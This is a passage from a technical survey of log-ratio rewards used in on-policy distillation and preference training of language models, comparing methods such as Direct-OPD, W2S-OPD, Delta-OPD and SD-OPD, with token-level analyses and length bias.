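Two of the students scored higher than the teacher before training and still improved. Plain OPD with JustRL as the teacher instead lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7 to about 50, close to JustRL's own level. A second pair, QuestA-Nemotron-1.5B minus Nemotron-1.5B, gave similar gains. The students Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B come from a different family than the teachers, but the two models in each ratio share a family, unlike in the MiMo failure.

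The reward is still easy to misuse. If the KL penalty is too weak, the student starts producing text that is improbable under both small models, where the ratio is large but means little. Feng and colleagues found that higher reward didn't reliably correspond to better validation scores, and that the best α differed between pairs. Longer answers caused a similar problem. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8 on the two competitions after 40 steps with answers limited to 2,000 tokens, but 45.6 with a limit of 6,000, probably because the small models' probabilities are less reliable late in a long solution.

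They also took several teachers from one reinforcement learning run on R1-Distill-1.5B, always subtracting the model from the start of the run. The checkpoint after 300 steps transferred less than those after 900 to 1,500. This fits Oh and colleagues' rule of thumb that a denominator too close to the numerator gives little signal.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, build a proxy teacher for each token by combining the raw output scores (logits) of three frozen models:

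softmax( z_start + α · (z⁺ − z⁻) )

Here z_start comes from the student's starting checkpoint, z⁺ from a small positive model and z⁻ from a small negative one. Since logits are log-probabilities plus a constant, the proxy has the same form as Direct-OPD's ideal student, with α in place of 1/α. The method, W2S-OPD, then runs ordinary distillation towards the proxy. A moderate α worked best. When α was too small, the student scored lower than one trained with plain OPD, and when it was too large, most scores fell.

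Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of contrast on the same student, Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode. They too call Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B "base" models, although the scores match those of the post-trained versions. The gap columns give the positive model's benchmark average minus the negative model's:

| Positive model | Negative model | Maths gap | Student's maths gain | Code gap | Student's code gain |
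|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | 33.9 | 34.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.2 | 6.0 | 36.0 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B given a correct hint | Qwen3-4B given a wrong hint | Same model | 1.4 | Same model | 1.1 |

On maths, the wider gap gave the larger gain. On code, the 4B/0.6B pair helped about a third as much as the other pair, although its gap is more than five times as wide. The positive model also changes between rows, so this isn't a clean test of the denominator, but it suggests that a difference in training transfers better than a difference in size. The 0.6B model is bad at code for many reasons, most of which presumably don't apply to an 8B student.

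With the first pair, the 8B student reached 51.8 on maths, above both the small teacher (48.8) and plain OPD (46.5). On code it reached 60.9, above plain OPD (58.7) but below the teacher (61.5).

### How the benefit changes with model size

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, compared plain OPD with a teacher-shift version across a whole family. They took the pretrained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 14B parameters, gave all of them the same supervised fine-tuning and then trained each one by reinforcement learning on school and competition maths. The results after reinforcement learning were the teachers, and the SFT models were the students. Their Delta-OPD subtracts the teacher's SFT checkpoint and, like Direct-OPD, has a KL penalty towards the student's start. (Their notation labels the SFT checkpoint "base".)

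They ran Delta-OPD on 17 of the 25 possible teacher–student pairs. It reached a higher peak accuracy than plain OPD in 12 of them, including nine of the ten where the teacher was smaller than the student. The benefit was largest with the weakest teacher. The 0.5B teacher scores 39.8% itself, and these are the peaks its students reached:

| Student | Plain OPD | Delta-OPD |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 61.4 | 65.3 |
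| 7B | 72.7 | 75.0 |
| 14B | 77.7 | 79.9 |

With larger teachers, the two methods stayed within about a point of each other. Direct reinforcement learning on the student still beat distillation from every weak teacher, so distillation is attractive mainly because one low-compute run can be reused for a whole family of models.

Bao and colleagues also measured how accuracy rose with distance from the starting model, defined as the square root of the KL divergence. Early in training the rise was almost linear, and it was steeper for Delta-OPD in 15 of the 17 pairs. Some of that advantage can't come from the denominator. In the five pairs where teacher and student are the same size, the teacher's SFT checkpoint is also the student's start, so it cancels and the two methods have the same objective. Yet Delta-OPD was steeper in four of those five. The way each method estimates the KL term may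 matter, and so may the number of checkpoints used to fit the lines, which was 40 for Delta-OPD and 30 for plain OPD.

For peak accuracy G, their fitted law for Delta-OPD is

1 − G = 1.02 · N_S^{−0.34} · N_T^{0.33} · (1 − G_T)^{1.01}

where N_S and N_T are the student's and teacher's sizes in billions of parameters (with N_T capped at N_S) and G_T is the teacher's accuracy. For the 7B student and the 0.5B teacher, the law gives a peak of about 75%, which is what they observed.

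The positive exponent on N_T means that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one teaches better. Bao and colleagues tested this with plain OPD on a 7B student. A 1.5B teacher that scored 63.6 brought the student to 77.5, while a 3B teacher that scored 66.0 brought it only to 73.8. The 3B teacher was an early checkpoint with a tenth of the reinforcement learning, so more of its score must have come from what it knew beforehand. This supports the idea behind all these methods, that a teacher's value depends on what its training added, which its score alone measures poorly.

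When the improvement was passed up the model family one size at a time, with each student becoming the next teacher, every chain scored lower than direct transfer from the 0.5B model. With Delta-OPD, the full chain reached 79.4 at 14B, while direct transfer reached 79.9. The losses are small, but they are consistent with the diminishing returns from later rounds of DICE.

### The missing comparison between base and SFT

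Denominators from all three stages appear in this work, but no teacher has been paired with more than one of its own earlier checkpoints from different stages:

| Method | Numerator | Denominator | Stage of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExOPD, default | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | The student's start, Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-4B | Post-trained |
| ExOPD with reward correction | Qwen3-4B after more reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | Post-trained |
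| OPD² | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, among others | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Pretrained |
| Direct-OPD | JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | SFT |
| W2S-OPD, main pair | Qwen3-4B after more reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B | Post-trained |
| Delta-OPD | Qwen2.5 after reinforcement learning | The same model after SFT only | SFT |

The wording of reward correction causes part of the confusion. Yang and colleagues describe the right reference both as the teacher before reinforcement learning and as the teacher before post-training, which are different checkpoints for any model with a supervised stage. Their own test used the first, and Heo and colleagues' version of ExOPD used the second.

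That difference does allow a rough comparison. Fang and colleagues and Heo and colleagues both ran ExOPD at λ = 1.25 on the same three teacher–student pairs, one group subtracting the student's start and the other the teacher's pretrained base. These are averages over the five maths benchmarks that both groups used, for OPD and then ExOPD:

| Teacher → student | Student's start subtracted (Fang) | Teacher's pretrained base subtracted (Heo) |
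|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct → Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6 → 50.7 | 45.9 → 46.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct → Qwen3-4B | 64.4 → 68.5 | 62.6 → 65.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct → Qwen3-8B | 67.9 → 68.2 | 64.5 → 66.9 |

Subtracting the student's checkpoint gave the larger gain twice, and subtracting the teacher's base did so once. These results can't settle which is better, because Fang and colleagues trained on maths alone and for longer, and each result appears to come from a single run. But they do suggest that the theoretical case against the student's checkpoint is weaker in practice when both models come from the Qwen3 family.

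Most of these methods also keep the denominator frozen, as *WDL-OPD* (2026) notes for OPD² and W2S-OPD. Gao and colleagues got slightly better results in reinforcement learning when they updated the reference to follow the policy, but their numerator was also still training, whereas a distillation teacher stays fixed.

Bao and colleagues' models would be well suited to a direct test, because each teacher has known pretrained and SFT versions. Repeating the Delta-OPD runs with the same teacher, student and training data, but with the pretrained Qwen2.5 model as the denominator, would show what the supervised stage adds to the reward.

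## Token-by-token measurements: style, content and length in the ratio

A log-ratio reward is a sum of per-token terms, so researchers can measure how much each token contributes. This matters most when the denominator is a base model, because post-training changes a model's tone and formatting as well as its skill.

### Which tokens differ most

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7b-chat answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most likely token. They then checked how the pretrained Llama 2 ranked each token. The pretrained model had the same first choice at 77.7% of positions, and the chosen token was among its top three at 92.2%. Where the token fell outside the top three, it was most often a word like "However", "Here", "Thank" or "cannot". Facts mostly appeared where the token was in the top three. In one answer, for example, the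 pretrained model would also have chosen the key word "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the breed.

The two models differed most in the first few tokens. Once an answer began with "Thank you for asking! The", the pretrained model could continue it fluently.

Ranks don't show how large the log-ratios are. A token that both models rank first adds 0.59 to the reward if its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Fang and colleagues measured the log-ratios directly. Their post-trained student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote eight answers to each of 1,024 maths questions, about 11.3 million tokens in total. The student, its pretrained base and a teacher (Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507) then scored the same tokens.

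Fixed text rules sorted the tokens into groups. Style-related tokens include "let's", "finally", answer labels and Markdown marks, while mathematical tokens include numbers, operators, variables and logical expressions. The mean absolute log-ratio between teacher and student was 1.226 at style-related tokens and 0.347 at mathematical ones, making it 3.5 times as large at style-related tokens. Between the student and its pretrained base, it was 4.1 times as large.

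These are averages per token, and mathematical tokens were about eight times as common as style-related ones (4.7 million against 0.6 million). By a rough multiplication, they still contribute about twice as much to the total. Absolute values also don't show how much style affects a ranking. If two answers both open with "Let's solve this step by step", the phrase adds the same amount to each and cancels. Style affects the ranking only where the answers differ in it, and Fang and colleagues didn't measure that.

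Style and reasoning are also hard to separate, because a word like "however" can be decoration or can mark the point where a model corrects its own mistake. The words that post-training raised most in the student include "suppose", "maybe", "try" and "strategy", while "straightforward" and, less encouragingly, "verify" became less likely. Compared with plain distillation, Heo and colleagues' teacher/base ratio favours "hence" and "however" and disfavours "try" and "verify".

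Training the numerator model as a judge doesn't remove the dependence on wording. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with one-token answers and frozen internal representations. After training, the implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens with exactly chance accuracy, however well the representations capture meaning, but an explicit reward model can rank them correctly.

### The training between the two models matters

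*RLCSD* (2026) compared two distillation teachers. With an instruction-tuned teacher, the tokens where teacher and student diverged most were mainly connectives and structural words. With a teacher trained by GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, these tokens were mainly digits, operators and words from the problem.

Reinforcement learning also changes fewer token positions than supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with versions trained from it. More than 83% of positions were almost unchanged after DAPO, a reinforcement learning method without a KL penalty, and more than 98% after the more conservative SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more, and they were spread throughout the answer. A base denominator should therefore give a cleaner signal for a model trained without the supervised stage than for a typical chat model.

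*On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether the few large changes matter. The pretrained model generated solutions to AIME 2024 problems one token at a time. Whenever the log-ratio of the reinforcement-learned model to the pretrained one fell below a threshold, the reinforcement-learned model supplied that token instead. Replacing about 10% of tokens this way was enough to match the reinforcement-learned model's accuracy. Selecting positions by the pretrained model's uncertainty, or by the overall divergence between the two models, required clearly more replacements. This is good evidence that a ratio to the base model can identify important reasoning decisions, at least when reinforcement learning is the only difference between the models.

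Word lists are weaker evidence. In *Sparse but Critical*, the tokens that DAPO changed most included function words and reasoning terms, while numerals and operators hardly changed, which is nearly the reverse of the list for the GRPO teacher. The same word can also change much more in some positions than in others. "The" was one of the most frequent tokens at changed positions, although most of its occurrences barely changed.

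### SD-OPD: using the student's own ratio to its base

Fang and colleagues turned the student/base ratio into a training method, Student-Delta On-Policy Distillation (SD-OPD). Each round works as follows:

1. The current student writes answers, and the student, its pretrained base and the teacher score every token.
2. For each token, the method centres log(π_student / π_base) by subtracting its average under the student, as OPD² does with the teacher's ratio to its own base. The result sets the strength and direction of the update.
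3. It centres log(π_teacher / π_student) in the same way and, again like OPD², skips the token if the two results have different signs.
4. The student trains on the remaining tokens. The updated student becomes the numerator for the next round, while the teacher and the base stay fixed.

The teacher therefore determines which of the student's habits to strengthen, but not by how much. On the initial student's answers, the check kept 71.4% of the total absolute log-ratio for "idea" and 13.8% for "strategy".

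These are average scores on six maths benchmarks:

| Teacher → student | Student before | OPD | SD-OPD | Gain over OPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct → Qwen3-1.7B | 25.02 | 42.87 | 52.64 | 9.77 | 62.03 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct → Qwen3-1.7B | 25.02 | 43.15 | 53.14 | 9.99 | 73.82 |
| MiMo-7B-RL → Qwen3-1.7B | 25.02 | 50.65 | 59.29 | 8.64 | 70.20 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct → Qwen3-4B | 36.07 | 62.79 | 70.55 | 7.76 | 73.82 |
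| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct → Qwen3-8B | 37.03 | 65.74 | 76.11 | 10.37 | 73.82 |

SD-OPD beat plain OPD on every benchmark in every setting, and it scored higher on average than ExOPD in all five settings. The 8B student also outperformed its teacher.

Fang and colleagues designed the method to put less weight on style, but their own measurements suggest that this isn't the main reason it works. The next table shows how many times larger the mean absolute log-ratio was at style-related tokens than at mathematical ones:

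| Setting | Teacher/student | Student/base | Student/base after the sign check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B teacher, original questions | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 30B teacher, same answers | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 4B teacher, GSM8K questions | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.3 |

With the 30B teacher, the checked student/base signal leans slightly more towards style than plain OPD's signal (3.5 against 3.3). Yet the 1.7B student gained as much from SD-OPD with this teacher as with the 4B one. These ratios were uncentred and measured before training, so the balance could have shifted later.

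Longer reasoning may explain part of the gain. Near the end of training with the 30B teacher, the 1.7B student's answers averaged about 6,500 tokens with SD-OPD and 4,700 with OPD. In Heo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 students were already much better at maths in thinking mode than in non-thinking mode, which Fang and colleagues used for both training and testing. Amplifying the student/base ratio may therefore bring out reasoning habits that the student had learned for thinking mode, though nobody has tested this.

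### Why an unchecked ratio to the base reinforces itself

When Fang and colleagues removed the teacher's sign check, training shortened the 1.7B student's answers from an average of 1,752 tokens in the first round to 30 by round 100 and 6 by round 180. In the final evaluation, all 10,560 answers were between 5 and 13 tokens long, and the student scored zero on every benchmark.

The cause is visible in the gradient. Let π be the current student and A(v) its centred log-ratio to the base for token v. At the start of each round's updates, the average update direction at a given position is

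E_{v∼π}[ A(v) · ∇ log π(v) ] = ∇ KL(π ‖ π_base)

Training follows this gradient uphill, so a small step moves the student further from its base. The formula does not depend on whether an answer is correct.

Suppose the base gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the student has drifted to 0.6 and 0.4. The first token's log-ratio is then 0.41 higher than the second's, so training favours the first. If the student moves to 0.7 and 0.3, the difference grows to 0.85. The student's drift therefore widens the gap in reward between the two tokens in the next round, even if the drift began by accident.

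Self-Rewarding PPO didn't have this feedback loop, because it kept its numerator frozen.

Freezing the numerator was a poor fix here. When Fang and colleagues kept the sign check but always used the initial student as the numerator, the average score was 34.47, against 52.64 for full SD-OPD and 42.87 for plain OPD. They argue that a frozen ratio can't build on what the student learns during distillation. If so, the feedback loop that ruins the unchecked run also produces much of the gain when a teacher filters it. Both ablations used only the 4B teacher and 1.7B student.

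### Rare tokens and mixture weighting

Junk tokens were a particular problem for Christian and colleagues, who scored all 85,517 tokens that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. Almost none of these is a sensible answer to a one-word question, and a logarithm turns small differences between tiny probabilities into large numbers. Their mixture weighting has this form:

½ (p + q) · (log q − log p)

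Here q is the numerator's probability for the token and p is the denominator's. With invented probabilities:

| Token | Denominator | Numerator | Raw log-ratio | Mixture-weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Freedom" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| A junk token | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 9.2 | 5 × 10⁻¹² |

The junk token wins easily on the raw log-ratio, but the weighting reduces its score to almost nothing.

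To test the weighting, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They compared the new model with the original using eight scores, and checked whether each score ranked those ten words highest. The mixture-weighted score did, as did three others, including one that treated every log-probability below −10 as −10. The raw log-ratio did not. This was a fairly easy test, because the fine-tuning had targeted those words.

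Some low-probability tokens are useful, though. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* found that the tokens with the highest log-ratios had lower probabilities than other tokens under both models. Even mildly filtering out the least likely tokens during reinforcement learning substantially reduced accuracy. Mixture weighting would shrink the reward for useful tokens like these too.

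Christian and colleagues also traced the preference for "Freedom" over "Love" back to pretraining. The pretrained Llama model already ranked words about achievement higher than Gemma did, and Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. Ten leading explicit reward models differed in the same way according to their model family. When Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on identical preference data, the difference narrowed, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs.

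An explicit reward model therefore doesn't avoid pretraining biases. In a log-ratio between two models with the same pretraining, the biases they share mostly cancel. This is a reason to choose both models from one family, but it doesn't favour the base model over the SFT model as the denominator.

### Length

Small differences per token add up over a long answer. If the log-ratio averages 0.05 per token, a 200-token answer scores 10 and a 1,000-token answer scores 50.

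The direction of this bias depends on which model generated the answers. On text sampled from the numerator model, longer answers tend to score higher, for the same reason as in Self-Rewarding PPO. On text sampled from the denominator model, the expected log-ratio per token is zero or below, so longer answers tend to score lower. This may explain why *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) finds that DPO's implicit reward correlates only weakly with length on data like its training pairs but substantially on answers from the trained model. A test on fixed answer pairs could therefore easily miss the length bias.

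*LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tracks the running log-ratio of Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B to a base denominator, Qwen2.5-7B-Base, across 32 solutions that Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B generated for one AIME 2024 problem. The total rose with the number of tokens in every solution, and longer solutions tended to finish higher. Wrong solutions are usually longer than right ones in such tasks, so the reward can favour mistakes.

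A single problem is weak evidence, but the result is more interesting because Open-Reasoner-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, which makes the base its theoretical reference too. At the exact optimum of KL-penalised training with a right-or-wrong reward, all correct solutions to a problem would have the same log-ratio, whatever their length. The upward trend suggests the real model is far from that optimum.

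The usual correction is to divide by the number of tokens:

r(x, y) = (1/|y|) · log ( π_num(y | x) / π_den(y | x) )

*Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report for a language model, uses this form in DPO with β = 5. That is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the ordinary sum for a 50-token answer and β = 0.01 for a 500-token answer. Normalising therefore makes the effective β depend on length, and the reward no longer matches the one in DPO's derivation.

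It can also replace one bias with another, because the differences between chat models and their bases are concentrated early in the answer. Suppose the first ten tokens of every answer have a log-ratio of 1 each, and every later token has 0.02:

| Answer length | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 10.8 | 0.22 |
| 500 tokens | 19.8 | 0.04 |

The sum favours the long answer and the mean favours the short one, although nothing in the example makes either answer better.

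Results from training are also mixed. *SimPO* found that removing length normalisation led to longer, lower-quality text, but its reward has no denominator, so that result may not carry over to log-ratios. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses a reference model, and adding normalisation significantly lowered its scores on ArenaHard and MT-Bench, which also uses a judge model. It argues that maximising the average reward per token undermines the total reward. A judge model's bias towards longer answers could also explain some of the drop.

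*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has and adds up their log-ratios. On average, this favours the same answer as the mean log-ratio per token, but the margin grows with the length of the shorter answer.

Chen and colleagues' per-character penalty makes no assumption about how the log-ratio is spread over an answer, but it removes only the average bias in one dataset, so it would need retuning for a new model or prompt set.

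### What this implies for a wide alignment gap

An alignment gap measures how differently two models perform, but not which tokens produce their log-ratio. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's maths while leaving more than 80% of token positions almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning can change tokens throughout an answer while adding only a point or two on ArenaHard, as with the Mistral SFT model in Xu and colleagues' grid. Two pairs of models with the same gap can therefore reward very different things.

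Some changes both widen the gap and distort the reward. If post-training makes answers longer, the numerator may score higher on ArenaHard without length correction, and its summed log-ratio may also favour long answers. The gap then appears to predict a better reward partly because both are biased towards length. More polished formatting could have a similar effect if the judge model scores it higher.

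However, removing everything that looks like style would be a mistake. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues found "cannot" and "sorry" among the tokens that post-training often changed, and these words can determine whether an answer to a dangerous request is acceptable. It matters whether training made them more likely in the right places. The Hermes models' Safety scores were much lower with the base denominator, despite its wider gap, which suggests that their supervised stage mostly failed to do this.
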